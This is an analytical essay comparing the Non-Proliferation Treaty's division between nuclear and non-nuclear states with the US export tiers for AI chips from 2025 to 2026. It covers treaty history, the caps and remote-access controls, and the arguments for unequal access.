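# Unequal access to nuclear weapons and AI chips: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and US export tiers compared

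## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides states into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any. In January 2025 the United States drew up export rules that similarly divided countries by their access to the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Close allies could buy the chips freely, most countries could buy limited numbers, and rivals such as China could buy hardly any. The United States never enforced these rules, and a narrower rule replaced them in November 2026.

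Each of these is a discriminatory regime: a set of international rules that gives different rights to different classes of state. Calling a regime discriminatory in this sense leaves open whether it is wrong. The UN Charter is another example, since it gives the same five states a veto in the Security Council. But the NPT has the longest record of open argument about the two questions that any such regime raises, which are whether unequal rules can last and whether anyone can justify them.

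### Stability and legitimacy

A regime is stable if it both keeps its members and still limits what its makers meant it to limit. Keeping members is not enough, because a treaty could retain every signatory without restraining any of them.

Legitimacy is harder, because the word has two senses, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) separate in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the moral (or "normative") sense if it has the right to rule, which covers making rules and penalizing disobedience. It is legitimate in the social (or "sociological") sense if people widely believe it has that right. Either can exist without the other, since governments may go along with an indefensible arrangement out of habit or come to despise a defensible one.

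Legitimacy in the moral sense also requires less than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to coordinate their support around it, and that refusing to support unjust institutions would be self-defeating because progress towards justice needs working institutions. If they are right, showing that the NPT is unfair does not by itself show that states should abandon it. They are also unconvinced by the simplest defence of such a treaty, which is that its members agreed to it. Many of the governments that consent to international institutions are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, and it is hard to see how their consent could give an institution the right to rule.

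The two questions may be connected. A state that thinks a rule is rightful still has a reason to obey it if circumstances change and it no longer benefits from obeying or fears punishment. Buchanan and Keohane write that support on moral grounds "may be more stable". In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Tannenwald (2013) finds that the long-term survival of the nuclear regime depends more on questions of justice than that of the regimes against chemical and biological weapons. This may be because the conventions on chemical and biological weapons forbid them to every state.

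### What a nuclear weapon needs

For a state that wants a nuclear bomb, the hard part is getting the fissile material, which sustains the explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a bomb needs between a few kilograms and a few tens of kilograms of it.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactors as they burn uranium fuel. In reprocessing, a plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

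Both processes have civilian uses, which causes most of the treaty's difficulties. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a state that has produced reactor-grade uranium has already done well over half of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

### What the articles require

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes in full, has eleven articles. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build for themselves.

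Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but the treaty never defines the word, as Hamidi (2019) points out in *Law as discursive resource*. Depending on how broadly the word is read, the ban could cover only finished bombs or extend as far as uranium enrichment.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state reports what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find, to detect any diversion of material from peaceful use to weapons. Safeguards must cover all nuclear material in these states' peaceful activities. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them. No member, including the five, may supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce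 it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Safeguards cannot physically stop a government from diverting material, and they depend on the government letting inspectors in. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran, a member, had still not given inspectors access to the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025.

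In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of every member to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Iran reads the article as granting a right to enrich uranium, Hamidi notes, and the United States has repeatedly denied that it does. The text does not settle the matter, since it mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Article V, now only of historical interest, also promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for large construction projects.

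Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article specifies no deadline or number of warheads, and it binds all parties, not only the five nuclear-weapon states.

The third paragraph of Article IX separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition does not refer to responsibility, need or good conduct. Because the date is fixed, no other state can qualify, and one that first tested a bomb later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving the bomb up. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which under Article VIII must be approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. Any one of the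 five can therefore block it.

Leaving the treaty, by contrast, is formally easy. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but it makes that judgement itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Euronews's *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026. However, Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman said the ministry had received no such decision and Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty.

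India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) lists them among the nine nuclear-armed states, along with North Korea and the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. In practice there are therefore at least three classes of state rather than the treaty's two, because these four have nuclear weapons without the legal status of the five.

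### The bargain struck in Geneva

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from 1962 to 1969, negotiated the treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States worked out a framework that suited them both, and the committee argued over the terms. Eight of its members, including India, Brazil, Sweden and Ethiopia, were aligned with neither Cold War bloc.

Hamidi went through the committee's transcripts, which show how much of the final text these states had to fight for. In August 1965 the United States presented a draft that resembled the eventual treaty but contained no commitment to disarm. Its delegate, William Foster, wanted disarmament and non-proliferation to proceed separately, so that neither would wait for the other. The non-aligned delegates wanted them in one document, and they secured Article VI. India also pressed for a specific timeline but did not get one.

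They also demanded access to nuclear technology. Brazil and India tied nuclear energy to economic development, and Romania, a Soviet ally, called its benefits the right "of every people". Ethiopia's delegate conceded that peaceful and military nuclear explosives were technically the same, but still objected to a treaty that would deny poor countries the peaceful kind. India's V. C. Trivedi coined the phrase "nuclear apartheid" during these talks.

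The non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in exchange for a right to civilian technology and a promise of negotiations. States have repeatedly quarrelled over an imbalance in this exchange. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted uranium, but there is no comparable procedure for checking whether a state has negotiated in good faith.

Hamidi finds that non-nuclear delegations helped build up the distinction between the two classes of state, and she thinks the great powers did not simply impose the treaty. Poland's delegate denied that non-nuclear status was discriminatory, and Brazil and Sweden liked to speak of "non-nuclear powers". She argues that the treaty endures partly because it gave weaker states an identity and a platform. The transcripts are evidence against pure imposition. They are weaker evidence about why governments signed, because they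 record what diplomats said in front of one another, and because two of the most vocal countries, Brazil and India, did not sign when the treaty opened. Brazil joined only in 1998, and India has never joined.

The treaty had 91 parties when its first review conference met in May 1975, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Only three of the five nuclear-weapon states were among them. The other two, France and China, joined in 1992.

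### How the expiry date went

The negotiators had also disagreed about how long the treaty should run, and they compromised by postponing the question (Selezneva 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*). Under Article X, a conference held 25 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970 would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

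This gave the non-nuclear states something to bargain with. A majority at the conference could choose a short extension, or a series of periods with a new decision at the end of each, though it could not end the treaty immediately. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, reported in 1995 that many non-nuclear states regarded the five-yearly reviews and a periodic decision on extension as their only leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states.

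The conference opened in New York that April and soon had three proposals before it. Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors. A draft from Indonesia and others, which would have extended it for rolling periods of 25 years, had 14, and Mexico had submitted a third text. South Africa had earlier sought support for rolling extensions. According to the Acronym Institute, it failed to win over enough non-aligned states and, under pressure from the United States and its allies, came to support indefinite extension with stronger reviews.

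On 11 May the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, observed that a clear majority supported indefinite extension and declared the treaty extended without a vote. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the outcome as "a consensus that a majority existed". Malaysia's delegate denied that the decision had the conference's consensus and claimed that a secret ballot would have gone differently (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). His claim cannot be tested, but 111 of the 175 delegations had publicly sponsored the extension, so a different result would have required many of them to withhold their support in secret.

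His objection to the substance is harder to dismiss. He argued that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche" and could be taken as permission to keep their weapons forever. He added that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970. Their combined total had been falling since the late 1980s, however. Extending the treaty for rolling periods would have kept it in force just as long in practice, while leaving members a legal occasion to judge the five nuclear-weapon states on Article VI. China, one of the five, called the treaty "unbalanced in certain aspects" and insisted that the extension did not give any state a permanent right to possess nuclear weapons.

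The sceptics did get something in return for giving up the treaty's expiry date. Kimball and Rydell list regular reviews with a wider brief, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a disarmament programme that included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and negotiating a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Canada's ambassador summed up the aim as "permanence with accountability". The permanent extension was legally binding immediately, but the test ban that negotiators finished in 1996 has never entered into force, and the fissile material treaty does not exist.

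It is unclear how much leverage the non-nuclear states lost. Most of them relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building bombs, so a threat to let it lapse would have been awkward. A discontented member can still withhold agreement at the reviews, which work by consensus, or leave. Withholding agreement has become common, and nuclear-weapon states do it too, as Russia did when it blocked the final document in 2022. The May 2026 review was the third in a row to end without agreement, and experts cited by Geo News thought the treaty would continue with diminished legitimacy, evidently in the social sense. In Iran, unequal status is now one of the arguments for leaving. Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), a hostile but specific account, reports that a hardline faction called for withdrawal in October. The faction objected to the division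 into haves and have-nots and argued that recent wars had shown Iran's need for a deterrent.

AP still counted 191 parties in May 2026, and there has been no second withdrawal despite more than a decade of failed reviews. Stability also depends on whether the treaty has kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, which is a separate question from whether it has kept its members.

### Why AI chips invite the comparison

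A few companies design the most capable AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A few governments can therefore withhold the chips, much as a few could once withhold reactors and enrichment plants. Chips, like nuclear equipment, are physical objects that officials can count, license and stop at a border. Both also have civil and military uses. The same processor can serve a hospital or an army, just as the same centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapons programme. But the legal basis for the controls is quite different. Members of the NPT signed it and received promises in exchange, whereas the United States wrote its chip rules under its own law and can change them without asking the countries it sorts into tiers.

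## How US chip rules sort countries, from January 2025 to November 2026

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. BIS tightened both restrictions in October 2023. It also extended the controls to chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Most countries could still buy chips without a US licence. Shipments to about 40 countries needed one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

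### A worldwide licence with exceptions

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, reversed the default by requiring a licence to ship powerful AI chips to any country, then exempting some countries. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. To justify the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites official assessments that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a more commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

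BIS (2025) divided countries into three classes, which law firms soon called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Their companies needed no licence if they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission.

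The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the export regulations list as Country Group D:5. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that group at 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would refuse applications to ship there by default.

The middle tier held everyone else, well over a hundred countries. BIS would presume approval until a country reached a fixed cap on computing power, and refuse after that. The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 under caps. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was in the same tier as Mexico, as International Business Times' *US Reverses Biden-era Export Controls On Advanced AI Chips* pointed out. Nuclear status did not determine a country's tier either. Of the five nuclear-weapon states under the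 NPT, three were in the top tier, while Russia and China were in the bottom one.

The NPT classifies only states, but the Diffusion Rule also classified companies, by where they or their ultimate parents were headquartered. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany counted as Chinese, and an Emirati company's data centre there could not use the German exemption.

US export law covers chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. The Diffusion Rule applied this test to AI chips bound for any country.

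The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so controlling chips alone would leave a gap. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted companies based in top-tier countries and would by default refuse licences to companies from anywhere else.

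However, the control did not apply to published model weights, and BIS said it would not stop anyone from publishing them. The threshold would also rise with the best published model. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match that model. The control could therefore protect only closed models' lead over open ones.

### What the limits allow, counted in H100s

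BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. TechCrunch estimates that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA repeats this estimate. It implies about 16,000 TPP per chip, which is close to the calculated 15,800.

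| Limit | TPP | Number of H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year (2025 rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 (2025 rule) | 790 million | 50,000 | 2 months |
| One approved company in one capped country, by 2027 (2025 rule) | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |
| Computing power that one data centre may rent to companies from embargoed countries without triggering a licence (2026 rule) | 12 million | 750 | 11 years |

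The last column assumes 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, which is plausible for training a large model. On that assumption, a determined government could still have trained a model large enough to fall under the weights control, but it would have needed to gather all the chips the country cap allowed in one place for two months. The cap would have prevented many such projects at once, or one much larger project. The limits are set in units of computing power, so a newer chip with twice the TPP uses them up twice as fast.

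Buyers and governments had several ways round the cap. A buyer outside the bottom tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap because BIS counted only licensed chips. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 per cent, to about 100,000 H100s.

The most generous route was for companies that BIS had vetted, called validated end users. A company could apply for approval to build data centres in one named country, with an allowance that started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and was due to rise to 320,000 in 2027. The 2027 figure was more than six times the cap for a whole country, and chips bought under the allowance did not count towards that cap. But a company from the middle tier could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.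 Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the middle tier as a conditional policy for countries that had yet to adopt certain safeguards.

Companies from the 19 top-tier countries could get a single approval for data centres almost anywhere, but they could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the tier. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. A US cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as India.

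The conditions for approval resembled nuclear safeguards. Companies had to account for their chips twice a year, let BIS review their records on site and have outside assessors certify their security every year. Applicants for the single-country approval also had to show how they would prove that the chips had not moved, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Companies also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from China and the other embargoed countries, a condition with no counterpart in the NPT.

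The biggest difference from nuclear safeguards is that, under the Diffusion Rule, the supplying country would have inspected its own customers. IAEA inspectors work for an international agency to which the inspected states belong.

### From caps to separate deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, and said that the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was unclear during that time whether some parts of the rule were still valid.

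The administration planned to replace the caps with access negotiated one country at a time. The announcement came during President Trump's visit to the Middle East. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that within hours, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

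Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that, to get licences for these Gulf sales, buyers had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home. If so, this condition was quite different from nuclear safeguards, because investment in American data centres does not show that a buyer is using its chips as agreed. It does keep more computing power on US soil, which was also an aim of the Diffusion Rule.

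In January 2026 the administration loosened the bottom tier too. Under a new rule, BIS would review applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Limited shipments to China followed under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but Chinese companies still could not buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

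A draft that became public in early 2026 would have brought back worldwide steps, this time based mainly on the size of the project. Tom's Hardware describes three levels:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get accelerated approval.
- Larger installations would need authorisation before they could apply for a licence, and would have to disclose their business and admit US inspectors.
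- Any organisation with 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would probably need its government to negotiate security assurances with Washington, and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The Commerce Department wanted the draft to turn the Gulf deals into a general policy. It sent the draft to other agencies in late February, but in March the draft's entry disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage. Tom's Hardware wrote that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the government over how to weigh security against American influence in the AI market, which is a plausible guess.

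BIS gave the UAE its own standing terms when it amended its country groups in July 2026. According to Legal 500, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. A shipment needs no licence if the buyer and every user are on a list of companies BIS has approved in advance.

### The remote-access rule

Separate deals left one large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, since no chip, software or technology passes to the customer. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly, and National Law Review links the growth to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

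The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. BIS released it a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such a case, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). WilmerHale's lawyers take the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

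The main control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to one that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined total for all such customers across data centres that pool their computing power, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

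Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew a licence was needed. An operator that begins renting out more than the limit needs permission even if its chips arrived years earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

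The 2026 remote-access threshold applies to what companies from the bottom tier can rent, while the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit applied to what one buyer outside that tier could own. WilmerHale compares the two and calls the 2026 threshold notably low, because the small-order limit was more than twice as high. The Diffusion Rule restricted rentals by purpose rather than volume. Companies that used its main exemptions could not rent out chips to train controlled models for anyone from outside the top tier, but they could rent out chips for running models. The remote-access rule is therefore stricter for a Chinese company that only wants to run models on a large scale, while the Diffusion Rule would have been stricter for an Indian or Brazilian company that wants to rent chips to train a large model.

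BIS's legal power to do all of this is doubtful. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to act. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill to that effect, but it has not become law. BIS also now holds that renting was always illegal where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

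### Five new countries, and limits on who may design chips

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the ground that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia argued against the unequal terms of the NPT in the 1960s or in 1995.

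Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, are exempt from this licence if their suppliers report the shipments every month. An American cloud company therefore does not need a licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips, but a Malaysian company does. The NPT has no equivalent exemption, since safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state apply whoever owns the plant. The US exemption makes sense if the concern is diversion and US companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage abroad.

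The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a "downgrading" of their status in the export control system. Before the rule came out, according to The Tech Portal, The Information had reported a list that also included South Africa and Norway, but BIS left both out. Norway had been in the top tier less than two years earlier.

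The third part limits who may design powerful chips. Under the new rule, a packaging company or a foundry (a manufacturer such as TSMC) needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorised". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers from Taiwan and two lists of favoured countries can count as authorised. Israel is on neither list, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption. This makes it harder for an excluded country to get around the limits on buying chips by designing its own.

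### Whether the tiers ended

The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide licence, the country caps, the small-order exemption, the data-centre approvals and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists two parts that remain: an exemption for companies that make and package chips, and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over AI chips made abroad.

| | Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
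|---|---|---|
| Licence by destination | Every country, with an exemption for companies from the United States and 18 partners | About 45 countries |
| National caps | 790 million TPP through 2027 for most countries | None |
| Renting computing power abroad | Limits on training controlled models for companies from outside the top tier | Licence above 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries and Macau |
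| Named exceptions | Higher caps for governments that give assurances | Approved companies in the UAE; US companies in the five new countries |
| Chip designers | No new limits by headquarters | Licence for foundries unless the designer is approved or authorised |
| Closed model weights | Licence at 10^26 or more training operations | No control |
| Status | Never enforced | In effect since 19 November 2026 |

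The 2026 rule is looser than the 2025 rule for most countries. Portugal and Mexico, for example, would have faced caps under the 2025 rule but can now import any number of chips without a licence, provided their data centres do not rent too much of their capacity to Chinese companies. The criticism that the United States ranks nearly the whole world is therefore much weaker for the 2026 rule.

A tier is a class of countries that an export rule treats alike, and the 2026 rules still have several. Most countries buy freely. About 40, including the embargoed ones, already needed licences before November, and the five countries added that month now need them too, with an exemption for American companies. The UAE has its own terms. China remains in the lowest class for the most powerful chips, though not for H200s. The tiers have changed form, however. The 2025 rule sorted every country on one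 scale and published the caps, so a government could see where it stood and what assurances might get it more chips. Individual agreements have replaced part of that system, and their terms depend on what each buyer can offer.

The new classes are also less settled than those of the NPT, which depend on a fixed date. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the UAE went from a cap to a presumption of approval. Malaysia went from a cap that the United States never enforced to buying without a licence, and then to needing one. Unlike a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, a country under the chip rules can hope to improve its position, but it can lose that position just as quickly. A government planning a data centre that will take years to build and pay for cannot be sure which rules will apply when the centre opens. The current rule is provisional, and BIS is taking comments on it until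 19 January 2027.

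## The case for unequal access

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run much of the Carter administration's non-proliferation policy, defended the NPT in a classic article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (*Foreign Policy*, 1985). He accepted that the treaty treats states unequally, but argued that states without nuclear weapons still have good reason to support it. The realistic alternative, in his view, is a world in which any state may arm itself, and that equality would be more dangerous for all of them.

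Nye thought this inequality acceptable only if the states with the weapons behaved well, which he defined in five maxims in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). Self-defence is a just but limited cause for having nuclear weapons. Their owners must never treat them as normal weapons, and must minimise harm to innocent people. They must also reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time. A government could therefore accept Nye's argument and still conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states have not met his conditions.

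### Why the unarmed might be safer

One argument for unequal access is that the risk of nuclear war or an accidental launch grows with the number of nuclear-armed states. Nine such states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and 30 would form 435. If each arsenal had a one in a thousand chance of an accidental launch every year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of at least one launch over 50 years would be about 36 per cent with nine arsenals and 78 per cent with 30. The treaty's negotiators worried about accidental wars and about "catalytic" ones, in which a third party sets off a war between the great powers, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021).

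This arithmetic leaves out any wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known academic critic of the conventional view, argued in 1981 that new nuclear states would be cautious and that their neighbours would hesitate to attack them. If he was right, a few more arsenals might make the world safer.

Ukraine is a hard case for Nye's side. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had assured it that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) argued that it was too simplistic to think that keeping the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe, and that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own. But the second claim is about what happens if every state arms.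 It could be true even if one particular state would be safer with a bomb while its neighbours had none, and each government has to decide for itself.

### The same argument applied to chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want states to compete economically but deter one another from racing for AI dominance. They also want states to cooperate to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their chapter on non-proliferation is about these rogue actors.

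The paper argues that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that states should restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. It places AI that can help design pathogens or attack infrastructure in the second category. An engineered virus can spread before anyone has a cure, and power and water systems often run for years on software with known faults. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway. The paper warns that AI could give a similar group the expertise to do far more harm.

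The proposed remedy is to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips stayed there between visits. Officials would also check that obsolete chips were disposed of, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

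Makers can build controls into chips, which is not possible with uranium. A chip could time signals from several known points to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if someone had moved it without permission. Chips might also need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these controls to stop all smuggling, and they say non-proliferation only buys time to make societies more resilient.

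To show how much chips matter, the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a developer needs many chips to train the strongest models, but much weaker evidence that a terrorist group needs many to do harm, since running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it. The paper therefore also proposes that AI companies guard their model weights well enough to defeat a well-funded terrorist group, and that states agree not to allow the release of weights for models with the skills of an expert virologist. US export rules do not ban such releases.

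### Spreading AI on conditions

The Diffusion Rule's defenders often describe it as a way to spread AI. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, took this view in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*. He asked how the United States and its partners could keep their leadership in AI and manage the security risks while letting useful technology spread. He answered that computing power gives governments leverage over how AI spreads, and that the rule positioned cloud companies from the top tier to supply other countries.

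On this account, a country in the middle tier could still use AI. It faced limits only on computing power outside what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called "trusted and secure environments". A hospital in Kenya could have used a model running in an American company's approved data centre without Kenya's government coming near the cap, though the company would have controlled the chips.

The caps themselves have a more practical defence. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presents them as an admission that officials cannot watch every buyer. With fewer surplus chips in circulation, fewer can end up in China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, add that controlling one group of countries at a time just moves the smuggling elsewhere. They predicted that new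 controls on Southeast Asia might push it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. When BIS tightened controls on four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, it put Brazil on the same list. That fits their prediction, although the listing shows only that BIS saw a risk of diversion there.

### The argument in four premises

Put in general form, so that it covers both bombs and chips, the argument runs:

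1. Some capabilities would be catastrophic if many actors had them. (A claim about facts.)
2. Those capabilities depend on a physical input that someone can control. (A claim about facts.)
3. Some state or group of states must do the controlling, because no neutral body can. (A claim about political facts.)
4. Unequal control is better than no control. (A claim about values, which also depends on how large the dangers are.)

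It follows that some states may withhold the input from others.

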